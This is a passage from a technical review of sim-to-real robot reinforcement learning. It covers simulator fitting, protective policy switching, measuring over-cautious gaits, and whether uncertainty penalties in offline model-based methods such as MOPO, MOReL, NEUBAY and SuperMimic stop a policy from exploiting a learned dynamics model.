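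Neither schedule helps if the strict settings at the end still make the fast motion impossible or unrewarding. The engineer then has to relax the limit late in training, but only as far as the robot's measured capability. The jumping robot could learn to land with a force limit of twice body weight, then train for the last fifth of the run with a limit of 2.5 times body weight, which its legs can deliver. Increasing the random variation in the policy's actions or starting some episodes in mid-air would help, as with a late switch to finer physics.

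### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Measuring the robot removes much of the reason for a wide margin. For fast or precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important dynamics first, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. Tan and colleagues did roughly this when they gave mass a narrow range, because they had weighed the parts, and inertia a wide one, because they had only estimated it.

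*Booster Lab* calculates another quantity that matters for fast motion, the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor as the joint feels it:

J(joint) = N²·J(rotor)

where N is the gear ratio. With a ratio of 10, the rotor's inertia counts a hundredfold. If the simulator leaves it out, a leg can change direction faster than the real one. Putting it in may slow the policy down, but only to a speed the robot can reach.

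ASAP instead fits a correction to the real robot's recorded motion. Gao and colleagues replay the robot's actions in simulation and train a second network to adjust each action until the simulated motion matches the recording. If the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands. The researchers then freeze this network inside the simulator and continue training the original policy there. When they run the policy on the robot, they leave out the second network.

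In tests between simulators, the correction reduced the average position error on the hardest motions from 148 to 129 millimetres in Isaac Sim and from 175 to 129 in Genesis. Adjusting only masses, the centre of mass and controller gains raised these errors to 165 and 186, so fitting a few familiar parameters isn't always enough. On the real G1, the correction reduced the error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick and from 159 to 112 for a basketball player's celebration that it had not been fitted to.

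The motions used to collect the data overheated the motors and damaged two robots, and the team corrected only the four ankle joints. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) also adapt a model to the robot's actual conditions instead of widening the randomization. They tested two-legged walking with a payload of 80% of the robot's own weight and on an oiled surface.

### A careful policy for emergencies

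Yu and colleagues train two policies, a task policy for speed and a protective policy mainly for staying upright, so that no single policy has to be both fast and careful. A separate network estimates how safe the robot would be if it took one more action from the task policy and followed the protective policy from then on. The robot switches to the protective policy when this estimate falls below one threshold and switches back when it rises above a higher one. With a single threshold, the robot tended to switch back and forth between the policies.

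In a new environment, both thresholds start at their most cautious values. The algorithm lowers the first over repeated trials until the robot fails, then lowers the second until the robot fails again, and keeps the best values found. The robot therefore fails at most twice while adapting.

These are the average returns in the changed simulators, with the number of failed trials in brackets for a more thorough search over the same thresholds:

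| Simulated robot | One policy with randomization | Protective switching | Thorough search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 402 | 1,701 | 2,093 (7) |
| HalfCheetah | 290 | 1,402 | 1,537 (9.2) |
| Walker2D | 1,000 | 1,656 | 1,947 (9.3) |
| Unitree A1 | 475 | 1,282 | 1,616 (10.3) |

Switching earned far more than the single randomized policy. The thorough search earned another 10% to 26%, so the robot gives up roughly that much by failing only twice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still behaves conservatively.

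On the hopper, the protective policy tended to take over when the robot was moving fast and tipping forward, which is when a person would want it to. But all of these tests were in simulation. On hardware, sensor noise would also affect the switch. The protective policy also has to work in situations where the task policy fails, which is plausible for a robot that can stop and stand but less so for one mid-flip.

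### Measuring over-caution

A robot's top speed is hard to interpret without the distance it ran and how often it fell. *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 6 metres per second for a Unitree G1. Inami and colleagues' G1 averaged 4.1 metres per second over its 100-metre race, including the start. These figures don't show which policy was more cautious, because a robot can briefly reach a speed that it can't hold for a 24-second race.

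Comparing a robot's actual speed with its commanded speed also helps show whether the cap is limiting it. In the 1,500 metres, the command stayed at 4.0 metres per second for nearly the whole race, but the robot's official time gives an average of 3.23. Raising the cap might not have made that robot faster, since it was already running slower than the cap allowed.

For jumping, the formula gives the height a robot could reach, which can be compared with the height it does reach. A robot whose legs can push with 2.5 times its weight over 20 centimetres could jump 30 centimetres, so a 12-centimetre jump uses 40% of its ability. The same jump would be 60% of the height possible under a training limit of twice its weight. The comparison should use the real legs' force, because using the training limit would understate how cautious that limit has made the robot.

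The amount of torque a policy leaves unused depends on how fast the joint is turning. A motor that can deliver 30 newton-metres at low speed may manage only 15 at the joint's current speed, so a policy that uses 12 at that speed has 20% left, not 60%. It also helps to record how often the policy reaches the simulated limit. If it never does, relaxing the limit probably won't change much.

Over a longer run, the unused margin may be heat. Inami and colleagues' program began to slow the robot when the motor electronics reached 120 °C:

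| Race | Speed cap (m/s) | Peak temperature | Official time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5.6 | 123 °C | 24.3 s |
| 400 m, first round | 4.0, then 5.0 on the last straight | 106 °C | 1:55.93 |
| 1,500 m | 4.0 | 119 °C | 7:43.89 |

The 1,500-metre cap was almost exactly right. The 400-metre robot finished with 14 degrees to spare, so it could probably have sped up earlier.

Low power use alone doesn't prove that a robot is timid, because the robot may be wasting less energy. Minitaur's learned gallop was almost as fast as one that experts had tuned by hand, at 1.18 metres per second compared with 1.21, but it used 189 watts instead of 290.

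## When the simulator is a learned model, does penalising its uncertainty prevent exploitation?

Penalising uncertainty can stop a policy from exploiting a learned dynamics model, but only if the uncertainty estimate is high wherever the model is wrong. No practical estimate guarantees this. In the clearest robot experiment, the policy exploited the model when the penalty was weak, the robot walked when it was medium, and the robot stood still when it was strong. Much of the other evidence comes from benchmarks in which the penalty also masks an unrelated fault in the learning algorithm. Some of the strongest results of 2026 come from a method that uses no penalty and instead keeps correcting the model with new data.

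### Why the policy finds the model's mistakes

A learned dynamics model is accurate for states and actions like those in the recorded motion it was trained on, but can be badly wrong elsewhere. As with a physics engine, policy training favours actions that work better in the model than in reality.

Suppose 100 unfamiliar actions are each worth 10 points, and the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will typically be about 15. The policy will then choose that action over a familiar one worth 12, which the model estimates correctly, and lose 2 points. Searching over more actions makes the problem worse, because with 1,000 unfamiliar actions the highest estimate rises to about 16.5.

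With a physics engine, the engineer could try a shorter timestep. A learned model has no equation to solve more finely. It predicts the next recorded state from the current one, so the recording interval sets its timestep, which is 20 milliseconds for a robot logged 50 times a second. A network retrained on data logged every 10 milliseconds would still be wrong about unfamiliar states and would make twice as many predictions per second, each with its own error. Wong and colleagues add that learned models generally lack the adjustable contact and dynamics settings of physics engines. Instead, the engineer can collect more data, or estimate where the model is unreliable and keep the policy away from those states.

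### MOPO's penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, took the second approach. They worked on offline learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and no new trials correct the model. They train several networks on the same data, called an ensemble. Each network predicts the next state and reward as an average and a standard deviation. The policy then learns from a penalised reward:

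penalised reward = r − λ·u

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the model's estimated uncertainty for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument for this formula is a lower bound on the real return. A policy's return in the model differs from its real return only because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next state. Let g be the effect of one such mistake, meaning the real long-term value of the predicted state minus that of the state the robot would actually reach. With γ as the discount factor, Yu and colleagues show that

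J_model − J_real = γ × (expected discounted sum of g along the policy's path in the model)

Now assume that u is never smaller than the distance between the model's prediction and reality, for any state and action. If a constant c converts that distance into lost value, then g is at most c·u. Setting λ = γ·c gives

J_real ≥ J_penalised

If the penalised return counts as the training return and the real return as the reference, the exploitation gap cannot be positive.

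The same assumption gives a second guarantee, provided training finds the best policy under the penalised reward. That policy's real return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's total penalty. For example, if the policy that made the recordings earns 80 and would incur a total penalty of 3, the new policy earns at least 74.

Both guarantees are hard to use on a robot. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, future rewards can add up to 100, so c is 100 and λ is 99. The distance in this version is a difference between probabilities, from 0 to 1. If a robot's motion is almost perfectly repeatable, a prediction that misses by a millimetre counts as completely wrong, so the penalty is 99 for a step that can earn at most 1. The bound still holds, but it isn't useful. Yu and colleagues also give a version based on ordinary distance between states, but it requires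 a limit on how sharply the value changes between nearby states, which they say is generally impossible to verify.

Their working algorithm uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and leave λ to the user, who should raise it if u understates the error and lower it if u overstates it. The bound's guarantee therefore does not extend to the working algorithm, even though the two have the same form.

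### A choice between two actions

Suppose a robot takes one action and the episode ends. Five models predict the reward for an ordinary step, which is common in the recordings, and for a lunge, which is not. The uncertainty u is the standard deviation of the five predictions.

| Action | Five predictions | Average | u | Penalised score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.14 | 9.86 |
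| Lunge | 6, 10, 11, 15, 18 | 12.0 | 4.15 | 7.85 |

Without a penalty the policy lunges. With any λ above about 0.5 it takes the step.

If the lunge is really worth 8, the models overestimated it by 4 points and the penalty prevented the exploitation. If it is worth 5, the policy still chooses correctly, but the penalised score of 7.85 is above the true value, so the bound has failed because u was too small. If it is worth 14, the penalty makes the robot score 4 points less than it could have. If all five models had wrongly predicted 12, u would have been zero and the policy would have chosen the lunge whatever the value of λ.

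### Halting and adversarial models

*MOReL* (2020) divides states and actions into known and unknown ones. When the policy tries something unknown, the model moves it to a state called HALT, which it can never leave, and gives it a large negative reward, −κ. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the working version treats something as unknown when the largest disagreement between any two models in an ensemble exceeds a threshold. In the example above, that disagreement is 0.4 for the step and 12 for the lunge, so a threshold of 5 would halt the lunge.

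Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. A halt prevents this, even if the unfamiliar stretch is short and leads to better states. But it limits how long a policy can gain from a wrong prediction. Under a soft penalty, a policy can keep gaining indefinitely if the model wrongly predicts a reward of 2 per step and the penalty is only 1.

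*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the halt but gives it zero reward. As with CaT's terminations, losing all future reward deters the policy only if rewards are positive.

RAMBO, a method from 2022, needs no uncertainty estimate. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a game between the policy and an adversarial model. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, put MOPO and RAMBO under one objective:

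maximise over policies the minimum over plausible models of J(policy, model)

A model is plausible if it agrees with the recordings. An adversary can't make the step look bad, because the recordings show what happens after a step, but it can make the lunge look as bad as the data allow. If the five models were the only plausible ones, the worst predictions would be 9.8 for the step and 6 for the lunge, so the policy would choose the step. Someone still has to decide how closely the adversary must fit the data, which is much like choosing λ.

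### Early benchmark scores

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. Three of its robots run in MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MBPO is the algorithm that MOPO builds on, and it has no penalty. These are averages over the three robots:

| Source of the recordings | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
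|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Partly trained policy | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| A policy's whole training history | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Expert mixed with a weaker policy | 24.4 | 43.9 |

MOPO's penalised policy scored higher than the unpenalised one on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was Hopper with expert data, where the penalised policy scored 23.7 and the unpenalised one 56.0.

Policies trained with the penalty could still learn behaviour that was not in the recordings. In one test, the recordings showed a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, but the new reward was higher for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's policy earned an average of 2,531 under the new reward, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and 14 for the policy trained without the penalty.

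Later papers report much higher scores. On version 2 of the datasets, Ni and colleagues report averages of 70.3 for MOPO, 68.9 for RAMBO and 83.6 for VIPO, the best method in their comparison. Small differences mean little because papers can report different scores for the same method. For RAMBO on Walker2d with expert data, Ni and colleagues report 68.3, while Sims and colleagues report 56.7.

In all these tests, MuJoCo stands in for the real world. The scores show how well policies transfer from a learned model to MuJoCo, but they omit the return each policy earned inside its model, so they can't be used to calculate an exploitation gap.

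### Does the uncertainty estimate follow the error?

A network's predicted standard deviation estimates noise, which is how much the outcome would vary if the robot repeated the same action. MOPO's u measures this predicted noise. Disagreement between networks instead indicates how much the data leave uncertain. Robot motion is fairly repeatable, so a network can correctly predict little noise and still be wrong about what will happen.

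Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tracked ensemble disagreement and predicted noise for the quadruped ANYmal D. Their model took 32 recorded steps as input, then used its own predictions to predict further steps. As the prediction error grew, so did the disagreement among the five ensemble members, while the predicted noise stayed low. This suggests that disagreement is the safer quantity to penalise for a robot like this, although they averaged the predicted noise over the ensemble, whereas MOPO takes the maximum.

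Disagreement can also miss errors that ensemble members share. Li and colleagues' five members use the same recurrent network and differ only in their output layers, so a mistake in the shared network could affect all five predictions equally and produce no disagreement.

Ni and colleagues plotted disagreement against accumulated prediction error for a simulated HalfCheetah and found a strong rank correlation of 0.80. But the lower bound requires u to be large enough everywhere, and training steers the policy toward any exceptions. Researchers have therefore kept trying alternatives. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the ensemble estimates as heuristics and mentions a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues that tried several of them in MOPO.

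### Failure with perfect dynamics

Sims and colleagues ran a simple test of whether model errors were the real problem. They replaced the learned model with MuJoCo itself and changed nothing else. A perfect model has no errors to exploit and no uncertainty to penalise, so scores should have risen. Most of them collapsed. MOBILE in this table is a penalty method, and RAVL is Sims and colleagues' own:

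| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, partly trained | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, with expert data | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is the short length of the imagined trials, called rollouts. To keep prediction errors from building up, these methods start each rollout at a recorded state and stop after k steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward Q of each action by repeating the update

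Q(state, action) ← r + γ·Q(next state, next action)

Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, can be reached only on the last step of a rollout. They appear in the update as the next state but never as the state whose value the critic corrects. Suppose the critic estimates the value of such a state at 50 when its true value is 10. With a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99, the state before it gets a value of 50.5, so the policy learns to move toward the overvalued state, and no update corrects the estimate.

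An experiment with a point moving on a plane confirmed the explanation. With 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes, learning failed even though the dynamics were exact. Supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, fixed the failure. On Walker2d, model errors could have explained the runaway values only if predicted rewards had been around 100 million, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10.

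The physics was correct, so the policy was exploiting errors in its own critic's value estimates rather than in the simulator. Uncertainty penalties help by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where uncertainty is higher. MOPO's advantage over MBPO is therefore weak evidence that the unpenalised policies had been exploiting their models.

RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates. With learned models and no uncertainty penalty, it averaged 77.3 over the 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. Sims and colleagues caution that models for these benchmarks are highly accurate. A robot with a poorer model could have both problems and then need both remedies.

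### A legged robot trained from recordings

Li and colleagues come closer to testing exploitation. They trained a model on recordings of ANYmal D following speed commands, then used PPO to train policies in that model at several values of λ. Each training round simulated 4,096 robots for 100 steps, or 2 seconds. They then tested the policies on what they call the real dynamics, but they don't specify whether that was the physical robot.

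With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model, but in the test the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 1, reward in the model rose steadily and the policy also did well in the test. With λ at 2 or above, the robot stood in place or made small, useless movements. The experiment compares reward inside and outside the model, so it is direct evidence that part of the reward earned under a weak penalty was false and that a stronger penalty removed that part. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the gap between reward in the model and in the test is uncertain.

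An invented example shows how one setting can produce all three outcomes. The last three columns give the penalised reward per step:

| Behaviour | Predicted reward | u | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunging | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Walking | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Standing | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The policy lunges when the penalty weight λ is below about 0.7, walks when it is between about 0.7 and 1.6, and stands still when it is higher. Walking has a moderate uncertainty u because small errors in the timing of a footfall change what happens next. A large penalty therefore discourages contact in general, including contact that the model predicts well enough. The robot can still use its full strength, which a low torque limit would prevent, but the penalty removes the incentive to do so.

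For the hardware trial, Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of motion (180,000 steps) as ANYmal followed random speed commands inside a virtual rectangle. The software redrew any command that would have taken the robot outside. A policy trained on offline data from the robot then ran on the hardware. The evidence is a video with no success rate, so it shows that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

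The real recordings contained no falls or collisions, and Li and colleagues found that the penalty alone did not make learning fully stable. The recordings also lacked contact labels, which are needed to calculate the reward. Adding simulated data with those labels helped, but it reintroduces a physics engine and any errors it has.

A further comparison of methods used three simulated tasks. Without an uncertainty penalty, walking policies fell or collided. In a reaching task with a robot arm, the penalty mattered less when the recordings covered the task well.

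### Choosing λ without trials on the robot

Most benchmark studies avoid this problem by testing policies in the true environment to choose their settings, which an engineer who has only recordings can't do. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that they did this and that the methods they compare against were tuned the same way.

Their results also show how much the choice of penalty strength, λ, matters. They added penalties of different strengths to their own method, NEUBAY, which normally has none. To make λ comparable between datasets, they divided the uncertainty, u, by its average over the recordings.

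| Benchmark | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, 12 running datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, 9 running datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| AntMaze, 4 maze datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The penalty's effect varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. A penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, and the datasets that gained most each did so at a different λ. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty removed most of the score.

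The engineer can at least use recordings to detect a bad uncertainty estimate. They can set aside every recording of one behaviour, such as turning, train the ensemble on the rest and check whether u rises where the predictions fail. Setting aside random moments would be too easy a test, because nearly identical moments would remain in the training data. Testing on an unseen behaviour doesn't measure how much a given error reduces the reward, which λ also has to reflect.

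A physics engine can narrow the choice further. Its errors probably differ from the network's, so a policy that walks in the learned model but falls in the engine may be exploiting the model. If the final choice has to be made on the robot, it makes sense to start with a large λ and reduce it, because in Li and colleagues' sweep too much penalty left the robot standing still and too little made it crash.

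### Planning further instead of penalising

Ni and colleagues argue that caution is the wrong default for some data. Their simplest example has two levers, and the data contains only pulls of the first, which gives a reward half the time. An agent penalised heavily enough for uncertainty always pulls the first lever. Their agent trains on many models that make different predictions about the second lever, and it remembers what has happened so far, so it learns to try the second lever and then decide which to pull.

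Suppose the agent has 100 pulls and spends the first 10 on the unknown lever. If that lever gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent stays with it and collects about 90 rewards, instead of about 50 from the known lever. If it gives a reward 10% of the time, the agent switches back and collects about 46. The agent risks losing about 4 rewards for the chance to gain about 40. A robot that experiments this way could fall, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

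NEUBAY applies this idea to simulated robots, using an ensemble of 100 models. It continues each rollout until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, which often takes 64 to 512 steps, far more than usual. Unlike MOReL, it doesn't penalise the policy for reaching the cut-off, because the critic estimates the reward that would have followed.

Long rollouts reduce the weight of the critic's estimate. After H steps, that weight is γ^H, so with γ = 0.99 it is 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. The lower weight reduces the overestimation that Sims and colleagues traced to short rollouts. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement instead of the maximum, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

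Prediction errors would normally ruin rollouts of this length. NEUBAY limits how far one prediction can move the state by rescaling the signals inside each network, a technique called layer normalisation. Without it, predicted states in one test began to diverge after about 10 steps. Ensemble size also matters. With 5 models instead of 100, the average D4RL score was 65.9.

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but only 3 of those leads were statistically significant. It did worst on narrow datasets of moderately good behaviour, ranking among the best methods on only 3 of 15. An hour of data from one competent walking policy is that kind of dataset, so penalising uncertainty still looks like the better choice for many robots. NEUBAY also relies on disagreement to decide where to stop, so a confidently wrong model would mislead it too.

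### Correcting the model as the policy learns

If a physics engine is available, the learned model can be updated as the policy trains. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid to copy recorded human motion by repeatedly running the current policy in MuJoCo Warp, training the model on the new data, and improving the policy inside the model. Each rollout lasts 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, and a critic estimates the reward beyond that. The objective contains no uncertainty penalty. If the policy finds an error in the model, the next batch of data is likely to show what MuJoCo does in that situation, and the model can learn from it.

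The learned model is useful because it is more than ten times as fast as the simulator at ordinary batch sizes. It also provides gradients, which directly measure how each action affects the return. Gradients are less reliable over long rollouts. In SuperMimic, lengthening rollouts from 64 to 128 steps nearly tripled the time to reach a target return and lowered the final return. NEUBAY can use much longer rollouts because it doesn't calculate gradients through them. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026), which builds on SuperMimic, keeps the 32-step horizon for copying motion.

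Liao and colleagues' policy failed on 25 of 129,514 motions in simulation after 3 hours of training on one graphics processor, and on none after 9.8 hours on two. The published SONIC policy, which trained for a week on 128 processors, failed on 179. A physical Unitree G1 also performed a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips. The cycle can correct the network's errors but not MuJoCo's, because the network learns those too.

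Dang and Edelkamp (2026), in *Trust What Repeats*, measured how much of the model's promised improvement is real. They took 5,456 states from a trained SuperMimic-style policy and asked the model how to change the next 64 actions to raise the return. Then they made a small change of that kind in the simulator and compared the actual gain with the predicted one. The size of the gradient, relative to the median in its batch, made a great difference:

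| Gradient size, in multiples of the median | Share of the predicted gain that the simulator confirmed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 3 | 89% |
| 3 to 10 | 45% |
| 10 to 30 | 7% |
| Above 30 | 0% |

Before any change to the actions, the return in the model was within 1% of the return in the simulator. This is close to a direct measurement of the exploitation gap, although both returns partly consist of the same critic's estimate. The policy's return did not depend on the model's errors, but some of its updates were toward gains that did not exist. With the original SuperMimic method, about 0.5% of rollouts had gradients above 30 times the median, and those gradients made up 22% of the total gradient size.

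Dang and Edelkamp therefore cap each rollout's gradient at 10 times the median. In a version with 64-step rollouts, the cap raised the average score on unseen motions from 0.920 to 0.950, where 1 is perfect tracking. Their full method also restarts training episodes at the moments where the model and critic predict the worst tracking. It scored 0.960, compared with 0.948 for SuperMimic. With the full method, 3 to 7 of the 11,828 test clips kept ending in falls, compared with 14 to 19 for SuperMimic. All of these tests ran in simulation.

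The cap needs no ensemble or λ, but someone still has to choose its level. It also discourages different behaviour than an uncertainty penalty does. For gradients between 3 and 10 times the median, about the same share of the predicted gain appeared in the simulator whether the robot was tracking the motion well or badly. So a penalty on difficult states would have made the robot avoid hard motions without removing the unreliable updates.
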